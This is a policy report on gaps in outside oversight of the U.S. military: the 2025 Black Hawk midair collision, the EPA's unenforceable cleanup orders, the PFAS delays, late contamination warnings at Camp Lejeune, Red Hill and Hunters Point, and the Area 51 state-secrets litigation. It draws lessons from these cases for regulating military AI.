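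The Black Hawk could not have broadcast its position because its transponder had the wrong settings. About eight minutes before the crash, the crew switched the transponder to a mode that should have started the broadcast, probably to make the helicopter visible to others near the airport, but it transmitted no position. The NTSB found no broadcast from the helicopter since the Army installed the unit in April 2023. The Army's check after installation had missed the fault, and the Army had no routine inspection that might have caught it later. Several other helicopters in the battalion also had incorrect settings. The exemption probably helped to hide the problem, because people had less reason to question a missing broadcast when the aircraft was allowed to fly without one.

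### The near misses before the crash

Airliners and helicopters had been coming close to each other near the airport for years. The NTSB collected the warnings after the crash:

| Source | Period | What it showed | Who had the data before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks of commercial planes and helicopters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude, 85 of them within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | FAA |
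| Airline pilots' confidential reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | Airlines and an FAA data-sharing program |
| Tracks of helicopters on the stretch of route where the crash occurred | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights exceeded the altitude limit at least once | FAA |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 24 reports, none near the airport | Army |

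Many of the 15,214 passes were probably safe. The radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other, and not all of the helicopters were military. Even so, the FAA had plenty of reason to look harder. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing this part of the route. The FAA did neither, and it also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to traffic on runways and taxiways.

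The Army had little idea that there was a problem. It did not take part in the data-sharing program or collect flight data that would have shown its helicopters flying too high. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. They told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns, but the formal system protected them less than civilian systems would have. They could not file hazard reports anonymously, and although they could report near misses anonymously, the Army did not promise them immunity. Privileged safety systems keep reports secret so that people will speak candidly, but the Army kept its near-miss data to itself without getting that candor.

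FAA regulations require airlines, but not the military, to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and checking that precautions work. The Defense Department's own instruction required flight-data monitoring, protected reporting by pilots and safety observers in cockpits, but the Army brigade involved in the midair collision with PSA Airlines Flight 5342 had none of these programs. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade had only one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he spent half his time on matters other than flying. Two months before the crash, an Army inspection had rated the safety management of the battalion involved 94 percent compliant. The Army does not expect to complete its version of a safety management system until the end of 2030, according to slides from the NTSB's board meeting, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and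 PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026).

The civilian rules would not necessarily have saved the passengers. The regional airline had a safety management system and still missed the danger, as did the FAA, which had far more data than anyone else. But the FAA had evidence it did not use, while the Army gathered none. The NTSB concluded that Army safety staff would probably have noticed the altitude violations if they had been monitoring flight data.

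The near misses are also relevant to how an AI law should define an incident. California's definition leaves out thefts and losses of control that injure nobody. Under a definition like that, the airport would not have had to report anything before the crash.

### Closing the gap

Congress's first response was weak. Section 373 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, requires military helicopters training around Washington to give nearby airliners a warning that their collision-avoidance systems can detect. A service secretary can waive the requirement for national security, after a risk assessment and with the Transportation Secretary's agreement. The Black Hawk would probably have met this standard, since the jet's system detected it. Homendy publicly opposed the section before Congress passed it.

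The House and Senate then passed competing bills. In November 2026 their negotiators settled the civilian provisions but were still arguing over the military ones (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). They announced a full agreement on December 7. The compromise, the ROTOR Act, would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). Lawmakers expected to attach it to a year-end package, possibly the government funding bill, but had not yet voted on it (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026).

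The ROTOR Act would keep an exemption for sensitive missions but narrow it. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The FAA would have to review the exceptions every year, and GAO would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. The Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight.

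This is a sensible design for any exemption that applies in space the military shares with civilians. On a closed training range, most of the risk falls on people who know they are on one. The jet's passengers did not know they were near a military evaluation flight, and that flight could have taken place with the broadcast on. Secret missions may still need to fly with it off, but the exemption should depend on the mission, and someone outside the military should count how often it is used. The same reasoning applies to a military AI system that operates on civilian networks, but much less to one confined to a military test range.

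## What happened when the EPA ordered bases to clean up?

In 2007 the EPA ordered the military to clean up Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey and Fort Meade, an Army base in Maryland. All three were already on Superfund's National Priorities List. The EPA warned that the pollution might pose an "imminent and substantial" danger to health or the environment. The Army and the Air Force refused to accept the orders. Both Superfund and the hazardous waste law applied to these bases, but no one outside the Defense Department was both able to make it comply and willing to try.

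### Why the EPA issued the orders

Superfund requires a cleanup agreement for each listed base. The agreement sets a schedule, requires the EPA's approval for the main decisions, and can include penalties for missed deadlines. The department had signed agreements for most of its listed bases. But in February 2009, 11 still had none after roughly a decade or more on the list, according to GAO's *Superfund* (2010). The department and the EPA disagreed about how many conditions the EPA could add to those in the statute.

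Meanwhile, the bases carried out cleanups on their own terms. At Tyndall, a 29,000-acre base near Panama City, the pesticide DDT was present at some 200 times the EPA's risk-based standards. By August 2010 the Air Force had spent about $43 million on cleanup there, but it made important decisions without the EPA. In 2003 Tyndall officials met with several other agencies, but not the EPA, and reportedly decided to leave DDT in the mud of a bayou where local people fish. In 2009 they proposed dredging the worst of it as a short-term "removal", a type of cleanup that does not need the EPA's approval. The EPA wanted a study of the risks first, including the risk to people who ate the fish.

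The EPA needed the Justice Department's consent to use its main Superfund power to order a cleanup by another agency. It had asked for that consent about 15 times and received it once, when the agency concerned did not object. It therefore issued the three orders under RCRA, the hazardous waste law, which does not require that consent.

### Why no court stood behind the orders

When a company defies this kind of order, the EPA asks the Justice Department to sue, and a court can compel the cleanup and impose fines. In a letter to the Air Force about Tyndall, the EPA (2013) wrote that if the site were private, it would "immediately seek court intervention" and could seek penalties of roughly $7,000 a day.

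The EPA could do neither against the Air Force. Only the Justice Department may represent the federal government in such cases, and its policy is that one executive agency may not sue another. Its lawyers give two constitutional reasons. First, the president supervises both agencies, so a lawsuit between them would let a judge make a decision that belongs to the president. Second, federal courts may hear only genuine disputes between opposing parties, and, as the department wrote in a 1978 memo that GAO cites, "no man can create a justiciable controversy against himself".

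The president could end such a dispute by ordering the Air Force to obey. But few presidents are likely to spend much time on a dispute over a bayou in Florida, and the agency that refuses prevails until the president intervenes.

The EPA can fine other agencies without going to court for some violations of the hazardous waste law, RCRA. The Justice Department confirmed this for leaking fuel tanks and similar equipment in *EPA Assessment of Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (2000). But fines for defying an endangerment order require a lawsuit, so the EPA again needs the Justice Department. RCRA has this gap even though it gives the military fewer protections on paper than any other pollution law.

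A civilian AI regulator inside the executive branch would face the same obstacle. Congress could authorize it to order the Pentagon to withdraw a dangerous model, but if the Pentagon refused, the regulator could not sue to enforce the order. Congress would have to give someone else the right to sue, as RCRA does by letting states and private citizens ask a court to enforce the EPA's orders.

### How the military responded

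Fort Meade's commander said the order would "seriously delay progress" on work already under way (Flanagan, 2008, *Army rejects taking lead on Fort Meade waste cleanup*). Air Force officials at McGuire thought their base's order was politically motivated and complained that it relied on an old list of contaminated sites. The EPA replied that the base had given it nothing newer.

The Pentagon did accept a fourth order, for a missile plant near Tucson, as ABC13's *Pentagon fights EPA on waste cleanup* reported. Cleanup there was nearly finished by the time GAO began its review. In May 2008 the Pentagon asked the Justice Department and the White House budget office to intervene against the other three orders. John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called this an attempt by a department "in flagrant violation of final orders" to circumvent the law.

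The Justice Department replied in December 2008 that the EPA had the authority to issue such orders. It did not decide whether the facts at each base justified one, and it said the Pentagon did not have to accept every extra condition in the EPA's agreements.

The Army then agreed to comply at Fort Meade. A base official now welcomed the EPA's monitoring, saying it "adds a little bit of structure", according to Capital News Service's *Fort Meade Will Comply With EPA’s Cleanup Orders* (2008). The Air Force did not change its position. It claimed "substantive compliance", meaning that its own cleanup achieved what the EPA wanted, but the EPA said the available documents did not support this.

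| Base | On the Superfund list since | EPA order issued | Response to the order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Meade | July 1998 | August 2007 | Army refused, then agreed to comply in December 2008 | Agreement took effect in October 2009, and the EPA withdrew the order |
| McGuire | October 1999 | July 2007 | Air Force never complied | Agreement took effect in December 2009, and the EPA withdrew the order |
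| Tyndall | April 1997 | November 2007 | Air Force had not complied by January 2013 | Still no agreement in January 2013 |

Maryland deserves some of the credit for the cleanup agreement at Fort Meade, but a template agreement and the Justice Department's opinion probably mattered more than the state's lawsuit. Maryland gave notice in August 2008 that it would sue the military to enforce the EPA's order, and sued that December, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment (2008). The Army signed an agreement six months later. But it had promised to comply shortly before the suit, and other bases signed at about the same time. In February 2009 the Pentagon and the EPA had agreed to use the existing agreement for Fort Eustis, Virginia, as a template for all 11 bases that hadn't signed, and seven of them had agreements within a year.

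At Tyndall, the template did not produce an agreement. The Air Force argued that it had to investigate an area only if the EPA first proved that pollution had escaped there. The EPA pointed out that, without an agreement, it could not get the documents needed to prove this. The EPA ended negotiations in February 2012. Nearly a year later, it told the Air Force that Tyndall was one of only two listed military bases without an agreement and again urged it to sign.

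### What GAO found in 2010

GAO examined the three bases but could not determine how far cleanup had progressed. The EPA had divided them into 37 areas, and the study that comes before a permanent cleanup was complete in only three, all at Fort Meade. That study takes about five years on average at federal sites, but in many of the areas it had already taken twice that long. The Pentagon, however, reported that it had finished work at 61 percent of Fort Meade's 54 sites.

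The difference arose partly because the two agencies count progress differently. The Pentagon tracks cleanup by smaller sites than the EPA does, so it can record progress sooner. It also counts a site as complete when it decides the site needs no cleanup, and the EPA had not approved some of those decisions. GAO warned that the bases might have to redo some of the work.

GAO also found that Tyndall had repeatedly failed to tell the EPA promptly about hazards, including lead shot on a school playground. GAO concluded that the EPA had little leverage over a base without an agreement, and suggested that Congress let the EPA fine such bases directly. GAO's *Superfund* (2009) had made much the same suggestion a year earlier.

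The Pentagon opposed the idea. It said that it had signed agreements for 136 of its 141 listed bases, that the remaining five were unusually complex, and that the EPA already had enough legal tools. The first point is fair, since most bases did accept the EPA's oversight. The last point is much weaker, because the EPA had just tried one of those tools at three bases and all three refused to comply.

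The EPA had failings too. It took about four months to comment on a report about old munitions at Tyndall, and by then the base had finalized the report. At Fort Meade, a contractor building family housing discovered an old dump in 2003. The EPA's manager at the base knew about it, but the agency gave no written advice on where to put the houses. Methane from the dump later reached some of them, and the Army had to evacuate the families. More power to punish the Army would not have helped there, because the EPA did not use the influence it already had.

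### Chemicals in firefighting foam

PFAS are a large group of synthetic chemicals, many of which break down so slowly that people call them forever chemicals. Some can cause health problems, including developmental problems and certain cancers. For decades the military used PFAS in a foam that puts out fuel fires. Crews sprayed the foam in training and emergencies, and the chemicals seeped into soil and groundwater on bases and in nearby communities.

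The department knew about the hazard for years before it did much. In 2011, its program for emerging chemicals issued a risk alert about PFAS-based firefighting foam, but did not require the services to act. Between 2014 and 2016, the services told their bases to find out where they had used or released PFAS. The department began testing in 2016, according to *Pentagon Likely to Continue Using PFAS-Based Firefighting Foam for 2 More Years* (2024).

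By September 2024 the Defense Department had identified 722 current and former installations where it had used PFAS or might have released them. It had decided that 131 needed no further action and had not finished the first checks at 10. The other 581 needed more investigation or were already taking interim measures, such as supplying bottled water or filtering groundwater. As of June 2024, none of the installations had entered the long-term cleanup phases, according to GAO's *Persistent Chemicals* (2025). The department had spent $2.6 billion on PFAS since 2017 and expected to spend more than $9.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and beyond, over three times its 2022 estimate. GAO expects the cost to keep rising.

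Not all of this delay is the Defense Department's fault. GAO found its investigations generally thorough, and tracing a chemical through groundwater takes years. The Energy Department has also been slow at its own sites. It had finished initial reviews at only about a third of the 57 it surveyed, according to E&E News' *Watchdog dings DOE for sluggish ‘forever chemicals’ reviews*.

The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Interim Actions to Promptly Reduce Risk* (2026) examined whether the department was protecting people during the wait for cleanup. It reviewed 23 of the 69 installations that reported interim measures and found that 22 had reduced the risk. At the other, an Army Reserve center in Pennsylvania, the Army had not taken any interim measures.

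The results were worse at the 512 installations that were continuing through the process without interim measures. The inspector general reviewed 60 of them and found 19 with conditions that might call for faster action, but no record of whether anyone had considered it. At Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, for example, one groundwater sample contained 2.2 million parts per trillion of PFOS, a type of PFAS, compared with a screening level of 4. Officials said that experienced staff can easily see when quick action is needed, and that moving to the next stage implied a decision that it wasn't, but outsiders can't check an unrecorded decision.

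The inspector general also could not tell whether the department had ever checked 82 closed bases for PFAS. The department agreed, in some cases partially, to keep better records, and promised new policies by March 2027.

### New standards and later deadlines

For most of this period the rules on PFAS were also weak. The EPA set no national limits on PFAS in drinking water until April 2024, when it limited PFOS and a related chemical, PFOA, to 4 parts per trillion each. The same month it designated both as hazardous substances under Superfund. Particle News' *Pentagon delays PFAS cleanups as GAO faults DOE over sluggish reviews* reports that the EPA indicated in 2025 that it would keep that designation. The EPA also said in 2025 that it planned to keep the two drinking-water limits but give water systems until 2031 to meet them, two years longer than before.

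The department gave itself some discretion in applying the limits. In a September 2024 memo, it told the services to act on private wells where PFAS from the military had reached at least three times the limit. Under the memo, exceeding the limit does not by itself trigger a short-term cleanup. A family whose well has PFAS at twice the limit may therefore have to wait while the department deals with more contaminated wells.

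The Defense Department then repeatedly delayed its cleanups. Under dates published in 2025, some would not start until at least 2039. Between May and June 2026, the department pushed back dates at nearly 200 more sites without a public announcement, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Delays PFAS Cleanup at Over 200 Military Sites*. At 15 of those sites, PFAS had already spread into nearby communities' drinking water. In September, the department announced new dates for 243 installations, the third delay in a year.

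A senior official told NOTUS that the department was finding more contamination as it investigated, that standards were changing, and that work was increasing, not pausing. This is plausible and fits GAO's finding that costs rise as the department learns more. A lack of money may be another reason, since the department's annual cleanup funding had fallen to a 30-year low, according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that often criticizes Pentagon spending. Most of the installations are not on the Superfund list, so the department largely sets its own dates and decides for itself whether it has good reason to miss them.

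### What did move the department

Signed agreements seem to have worked best. Defense officials told GAO that in the early 1990s they gave bases with agreements priority for cleanup money. An agreement makes the cleanup schedule legally binding, and missing it can bring penalties. Fort Meade's agreement allows penalties of up to $10,000 a week, according to EPA's *Agencies Finalize Agreement for Cleanup at Fort Meade* (2009). That is very little relative to the Army's budget, but a base commander would still have to explain it.

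States have had mixed success. Since Congress strengthened the hazardous waste law in 1992, they have been able to fine bases under it, and Maryland showed that they can also go to court over an EPA order. Florida instead negotiated with the Air Force and in 2012 proposed its own oversight agreement for Tyndall, which the EPA said could not replace the federal one. Several states set limits for PFAS in drinking water before the EPA did. But as of 2021, the Defense Department had not acted where water exceeded a state's limit but met the EPA's looser, nonbinding advisory level. That December, it issued guidance on using state limits in its short-term cleanups.

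Congress got results when it set a deadline. In the fiscal 2020 defense act, it ordered the military to stop using PFAS foam on land after October 1, 2024. The services planned and budgeted for its replacement, and the Defense Department wrote a specification for a PFAS-free foam, though it expected to need waivers until October 2026.

Congress has not set equivalent deadlines for cleaning up the contamination. It has mostly required the department to provide information, including cost reports and a public website about PFAS cleanup. The department removed its old schedule from that website in mid-2026, according to a news excerpt circulated by Siegel (2026), who runs an environmental oversight group. Reporters noticed the new dates, and two dozen senators demanded that Defense Secretary Hegseth reverse the delays. In September the department told lawmakers and reporters about the next round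 of delays before carrying it out.

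## How late were people told about contamination, and why?

A late cleanup does less harm if people know about the pollution and can avoid it. At three Navy and Marine Corps sites, officials had warning signs months or years before the people at risk heard anything. Industrial solvents got into the tap water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina. Fuel got into a drinking-water well at Red Hill, a Navy fuel depot in Hawaii. A laboratory reported plutonium in an air sample from Hunters Point, a former Navy shipyard in San Francisco.

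| Place | First clear warning inside the military | First warning to the people at risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Lejeune, Hadnot Point water system | August 1982 | December 1984 | 2 years 4 months |
| Camp Lejeune, Tarawa Terrace water system | August 1982 | April 1985 | 2 years 8 months |
| Camp Lejeune, people who had moved away | August 1982 | Congress ordered direct notice in January 2008 | More than 25 years |
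| Red Hill, missing fuel | May 2021 | Late November 2021 | More than 6 months |
| Red Hill, second spill | November 20, 2021 | Late November 2021 | About 9 days |
| Hunters Point | March 2025 | October 2025 | About 7 months |

A longer delay in telling people did not necessarily mean more harm. The seven-month delay at Hunters Point may have hurt nobody, because the plutonium result was probably a laboratory error. At Red Hill, families were drinking water contaminated with fuel within days of the second spill.

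### Camp Lejeune

Camp Lejeune's drinking water came from more than 100 wells, which fed eight separate systems. In October 1980, a regional Navy engineering office tested a single sample that combined water from all eight. Mixing would have diluted contamination from any one system, but the laboratory still detected 11 chemicals, including TCE, a metal degreaser. According to a base memo cited in GAO's *Defense Health Care* (2007), the Navy office had the water tested because North Carolina had just taken over enforcement of drinking-water law, and the office was concerned that state testing might find problems the Navy had missed.

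Over the next year an Army laboratory ran a different test on water from the Hadnot Point system, and unidentified chemicals interfered with the test in half of the samples. A laboratory official wrote by hand on two of the reports that the water was "highly contaminated". The regional office held the results back until all the planned tests were done. Base staff learned this in July 1981 and had to ask for copies.

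In August 1982 a private laboratory told the base that the chemicals were TCE and the dry-cleaning solvent PCE. Hadnot Point's water contained both, and Tarawa Terrace's contained PCE. The laboratory wrote that the levels appeared to be high and more important for health than the chlorination byproducts it had been hired to measure. It raised the contamination again that December and in 1983. Former base officials told GAO that they took no action.

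Officials explained the delay partly by saying that they knew little about the chemicals, for which the EPA had no enforceable limits until 1989 and 1992. The test results also varied widely. One Hadnot Point sample from May 1982 had 1,400 parts per billion of TCE, while two from July had about 20. Officials attributed the high readings to spilled paint or laboratory mistakes. They did not know that the base rotated its wells, so the level of contamination depended on which wells were running.

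Much of this sounds like honest confusion. The officials' other reason, that the levels were generally below the EPA's guidance, is less convincing. The guidance for long-term exposure to PCE was 20 parts per billion, and the Tarawa Terrace samples contained 76 to 104. The guidance assumed 70 years of drinking the water, and families stayed on the base for about two. The comparison was therefore not clear-cut, but it gave officials a good reason to ask a toxicologist.

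The base did not test individual wells until 1984, under a separate Navy program to find old pollution. It closed the first contaminated well that November and had closed ten by February 1985. The base newspaper reported the Hadnot Point closures in December 1984. In April 1985 the commanding general told Tarawa Terrace residents that two wells had "minute (trace) amounts" of several chemicals. One of those wells had tested at 1,580 parts per billion of PCE, more than 300 times the limit the EPA later set.

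Even a candid notice would not have reached most of the people who had drunk the water. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal health agency, has since modeled how the chemicals spread. In *About Camp Lejeune, NC*, it estimates that PCE at Tarawa Terrace exceeded today's limit for 346 months, starting in November 1957, and that the Hadnot Point contamination dated from 1953. Families moved away every two years or so, so most of those affected had left long before the first newspaper article.

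Some former residents may first have heard of the contamination from a researcher. Between 1999 and 2002, ATSDR telephoned 12,598 parents to ask about birth defects and childhood cancers, according to its *Camp Lejeune Timeline*. The fiscal 2008 defense act ordered the Navy to try to find and notify former residents directly. It also required a health survey, which ATSDR mailed in 2011.

The evidence of harm also came late. In 1997 ATSDR concluded that the water was unlikely to have given adults cancer. It withdrew that assessment in 2009, after learning that a third water system had sometimes carried contaminated water and that the assessment had given too little prominence to benzene, a known carcinogen, in the wells. A large ATSDR study released in 2024 compared Marines and sailors stationed at Camp Lejeune between 1975 and 1985 with others at Camp Pendleton in California, where the water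 did not have this contamination. The Lejeune group had at least a 20 percent higher risk of several cancers, including acute myeloid leukemia and cancers of the thyroid and esophagus. The study had no data on individuals' smoking, and smoking could account for part of the difference in some of these cancers. Earlier notice could have prompted people to see a doctor sooner or to sue before the legal deadline. Congress did not give people who had missed that deadline a way to sue until it passed the Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022.

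Official inquiries did not find a cover-up. A panel chartered by the Marine Corps concluded in 2004 that the Corps had acted responsibly but communicated badly, and EPA criminal investigators found no violation of federal law. A newspaper investigation by Levesque, however, reports that the base sent North Carolina officials summaries of its water tests that omitted the contamination, and that the laboratory alerted the state. State officials demanded the original reports, never received them and eventually gave up.

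### Red Hill

The Red Hill depot stored fuel in huge underground tanks, and one of the Navy's main drinking-water wells was inside the same tunnel complex. On May 6, 2021, fuel spilled during a transfer between tanks. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2022) reported that staff thought 1,618 gallons had leaked and that they had recovered all but 38. They noticed that one tank was short by about 20,000 gallons but assumed the fuel was still in the pipes and did not tell senior leaders.

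Most of the missing fuel had run into a pipe in the fire-suppression system and stayed there for six months. During the investigation of the May spill, several Navy leaders doubted that a contractor's report had accounted for the shortfall. The Navy released the report anyway without further review, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

State regulators learned of the spill a day late, after the local press had reported it, according to The Maritime Executive. The Defense Department's inspector general found that the Navy never told them about the missing fuel (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2024). The state health department needed this information because it regulates underground fuel tanks. If it had known, it might have insisted on a search for the 20,000 gallons of fuel, which were near a drinking-water well. Nobody was drinking the fuel in May, so a report then could have prevented the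 exposure altogether.

On November 20 a worker driving a trolley through the tunnel hit a valve on the fire-suppression pipe and cracked it, spilling up to 19,377 gallons. Officials at first thought the liquid was water. According to Task & Purpose, the fumes were so strong that one man had to leave and wash his burning eyes, but commanders passed on conflicting accounts of the spill for days. On the night of the spill, an employee of the Navy's water utility went to the site, opened the door to the well shaft, saw no fuel inside and left.

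Around Thanksgiving, fuel flowed through a drain into the well that supplied about 90,000 people at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam. On November 28 residents began complaining that their tap water smelled of fuel. The next day the base commander told them that he and his staff were drinking the water and that there was no immediate sign it was unsafe. By the end of the month the state health department had told everyone on the Navy's system not to drink the water, and on December 2 the Navy confirmed that the well contained petroleum. About 4,000 families had to leave their homes for months.

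The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the 6 May 2021 and 20 November 2021 Incidents* (2022) attributed the contamination to human error, inadequate training for emergencies and confusion over who was in charge. At least five military organizations had some responsibility for the depot, and several of the agreements dividing the work had expired. The vice chief of naval operations blamed "seams in accountability" and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. The inspector general also found that the Navy had missed four chances to activate emergency measures in November 2021.

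Red Hill may not have been unusual. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, recommended a review of 48 military fuel depots worldwide and warned that others might have similar problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple errors poisoned Pearl Harbor water, U.S. Navy report says* (2022).

### Hunters Point

The Hunters Point shipyard is a Superfund site that now has hundreds of homes. The Navy's cleanup contractor monitors the air there for dust and radioactive material. In November 2024 the contractor collected a filter that had sampled the air in an area called Parcel C for a week. A laboratory reported plutonium-239 at about twice the site's action level, the threshold at which the Navy must investigate and reduce dust.

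Laboratory analysis at the site normally takes about four months. The Navy learned of the result in March 2025 and told the EPA, two state regulators and the city in October. On October 30 the city's health department wrote to residents, and its health officer, Susan Philip, demanded an explanation from the Navy.

Any danger was tiny. According to the U.S. Navy (2025), someone who breathed that air for the whole week would have received less than an eighth of the radiation dose from a round-trip flight between San Francisco and New York. A retest in May 2025 detected no plutonium, and neither did tests of more than 200 other samples since July 2023. In April 2026 the EPA (2026) concluded that a laboratory error was very likely. Scans at the shipyard had shown nothing unusual before the filter was shipped, and the laboratory also got positive results from some blank filters that had never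 been exposed to the site's air.

The Navy said it had wanted to check a doubtful result before making it public. That is reasonable, since a false report of plutonium would frighten people for nothing. But its crews had stopped work for a safety review and wet the ground more often in response to the reading. The Navy took the result seriously enough to protect its own workers, so it could at least have called the health department.

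Telling the regulators earlier might also have settled the question sooner. The Navy studied the result for about seven months before sharing it. The EPA brought in its own radiation laboratory in November 2025, and by January the two agencies agreed on the likely cause, though the EPA had the Navy's earlier work to draw on. Outsiders could also have checked whether work on the site was a possible cause. A letter from the San Francisco Department of Public Health, *Request for Information Regarding Plutonium-239 Air Monitoring Exceedance at Parcel C* (2025), linked the sample to a period of asphalt grinding, while the Navy said it could not attribute the result to any work on the site.

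Philip told city supervisors that she was more concerned about the failure to notify regulators, according to Mission Local (2025). Kai Vetter, a nuclear engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, called the health impact negligible but the damage to public perception considerable, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The city asked for immediate notice in future and the full laboratory data, according to its redevelopment agency (OCII, 2025). The Navy and its regulators have since agreed on new notification procedures.

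### Why the warnings stayed inside

Classification seems to explain little of the delays. The withheld information was tap-water tests, a shortfall in a fuel tank and a reading from an air filter. Officials cited uncertainty and misunderstanding, not military secrets, when they explained themselves to GAO, the Navy's investigators and the city. Camp Lejeune eventually printed the news in its own paper, and the Navy posts air data from Hunters Point online. The public copy of the Red Hill investigation bears the words "Marking Removed", so the Navy had restricted it in some way, but the deletions in its opening pages are names withheld for privacy. The Hawaiʻi Department of Health published the report in June 2022 "in the interest of transparency", according to its *DOH releases Red Hill defueling plan, command investigation* (2022).

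However, these three cases are a biased sample because they all became public, and a hazard at a secret site such as Area 51 would be much less likely to become public. The cases show that the military can keep people uninformed for a long time without classifying anything, but they don't show that classification rarely hides hazards.

The chain of command did more to delay the warnings. At Camp Lejeune, the base's staff thought the regional Navy office was their environmental expert, while officials at that office thought their job was to help when asked. Each could therefore assume the other would act. At Red Hill, the people in the tunnel knew the liquid was mostly fuel before some of their commanders did.

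Officials also often made plain mistakes, and these usually delayed disclosure. When results were ambiguous, officials at Camp Lejeune suspected spilled paint, and staff at Red Hill decided that the missing fuel was in a pipeline. At Hunters Point the Navy suspected the laboratory, probably correctly. Each explanation was plausible, and each meant that officials did not yet have to tell anyone outside. An organization that will have to pay for a problem and be held responsible for it is badly placed to decide alone whether the problem is real.

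Poor records did the most harm later, when ATSDR tried to work out who had been exposed. Its first study of births at Camp Lejeune counted some exposed mothers as unexposed because the agency did not know which water they had received. In 2010, ATSDR and the Navy still had to set up a joint group to find the base's documents, and the search took two years.

Fear of cost is the hardest cause of delay to prove, since few officials would write it down. The Navy had obvious reasons to worry about money and embarrassment, especially at Hunters Point, where the city plans a large housing development. But none of the official inquiries showed that anyone withheld a result to save money.

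Outsiders usually had to push for disclosure. At Camp Lejeune, a private laboratory repeatedly warned the Navy, although the Navy's own well tests led to the first notices. Former residents had no right to direct notice until Congress gave them one. At Red Hill, residents could smell the fuel, and the state told them to stop drinking the water while the Navy was still reassuring them. At Hunters Point, the Navy itself told the regulators, but late, and the city then told the public.

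The same delays could occur under an AI law. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. In May 2021, people at Red Hill believed that some fuel was unaccounted for, not that they had discovered a disaster. Officials might similarly spend months deciding whether unexplained copying of a model's weights from a military server was a theft. Requiring early reports would produce false alarms like the one at Hunters Point, but these need not frighten anyone if the reports stay confidential, as California's do.

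### The Toxics Release Inventory

The law that created the United States' public register of industrial pollution does not bind federal agencies. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires covered facilities to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The duty falls on "persons", which the act defines to include companies, states and cities but not federal agencies. A contractor that runs a weapons plant for the Army must therefore report, even though the act does not cover the Army itself.

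President Bill Clinton filled this gap in 1993 with Executive Order 12856, which required federal agencies to report as if they were private companies. Later presidents replaced it with other orders on how agencies should manage their environmental impact. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked a series of Biden-era environmental orders, according to a chart by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025). They included President Joe Biden's order on federal sustainability, the latest in the line that began with Clinton's.

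It is unclear whether military bases still have a binding duty to report. The Defense Department could keep reporting as a matter of policy, much as the Navy applies OSHA standards to sailors, but if it stopped, residents would have little legal basis for demanding the figures.

The inventory would not have prevented the delay in any of the three cases. Congress created it after Camp Lejeune had closed its wells, and it does not collect individual air readings like the one at Hunters Point. Reports are due in July for the previous calendar year, so Red Hill's families would have waited more than seven months to read about the fuel in their water. The inventory is more useful for revealing slow, routine pollution that nobody has asked about. For federal facilities, however, the reporting requirement has depended on each president's willingness to keep it.

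## Can courts and records requests reach a hidden safety failure?

People who suspect a hazard on a military base can sue or request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without waiting for a regulator. Both methods have sometimes pushed the government to act, but they work badly when the Defense Department holds the evidence and can call it secret. Troops also generally cannot sue the government over injuries in service.

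### Burning waste at Area 51

Former workers at Area 51, the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, alleged that crews burned hazardous waste there in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They blamed the smoke for breathing problems, cancers and skin rashes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In 1994 workers and their families brought two lawsuits under RCRA, the hazardous waste law, which lets private citizens sue polluters and the EPA.

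Neither suit sought compensation. Helen Frost, a worker's widow, and others sued the Air Force to make it stop the burning and pay fines. The other suit, named after Stella Kasza, a sheet-metal worker's widow, sought a court order making the EPA inspect the site and publish its findings.

The Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege in Frost's suit, which lets the government keep military secrets out of court. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, and gives the government's view the "utmost deference". If the judge accepts the claim, the other side cannot have the evidence, however badly it needs it.

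Plaintiffs can sometimes still win with evidence from other sources. But a judge will dismiss the case if the plaintiffs cannot prove it without the secret material, if the defendant would need that material for a valid defense, or if the whole subject of the lawsuit is secret.

Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She relied on the mosaic theory, which holds that an adversary can piece together a secret from facts that look harmless alone. For instance, an adversary might guess what an aircraft was made of from an unusual chemical in the ash. The Air Force would not confirm that hazardous waste had ever been at the site. All of Frost's claims depended on proving that it had, so the trial judge, Philip Pro, ruled for the Air Force. He treated the privilege as absolute even though the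 workers alleged crimes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Frost v. Perry* (1996).

The workers lost their appeal to the Ninth Circuit in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The judges read the Air Force's classified declarations in private and concluded that the very subject of Frost's suit was a state secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

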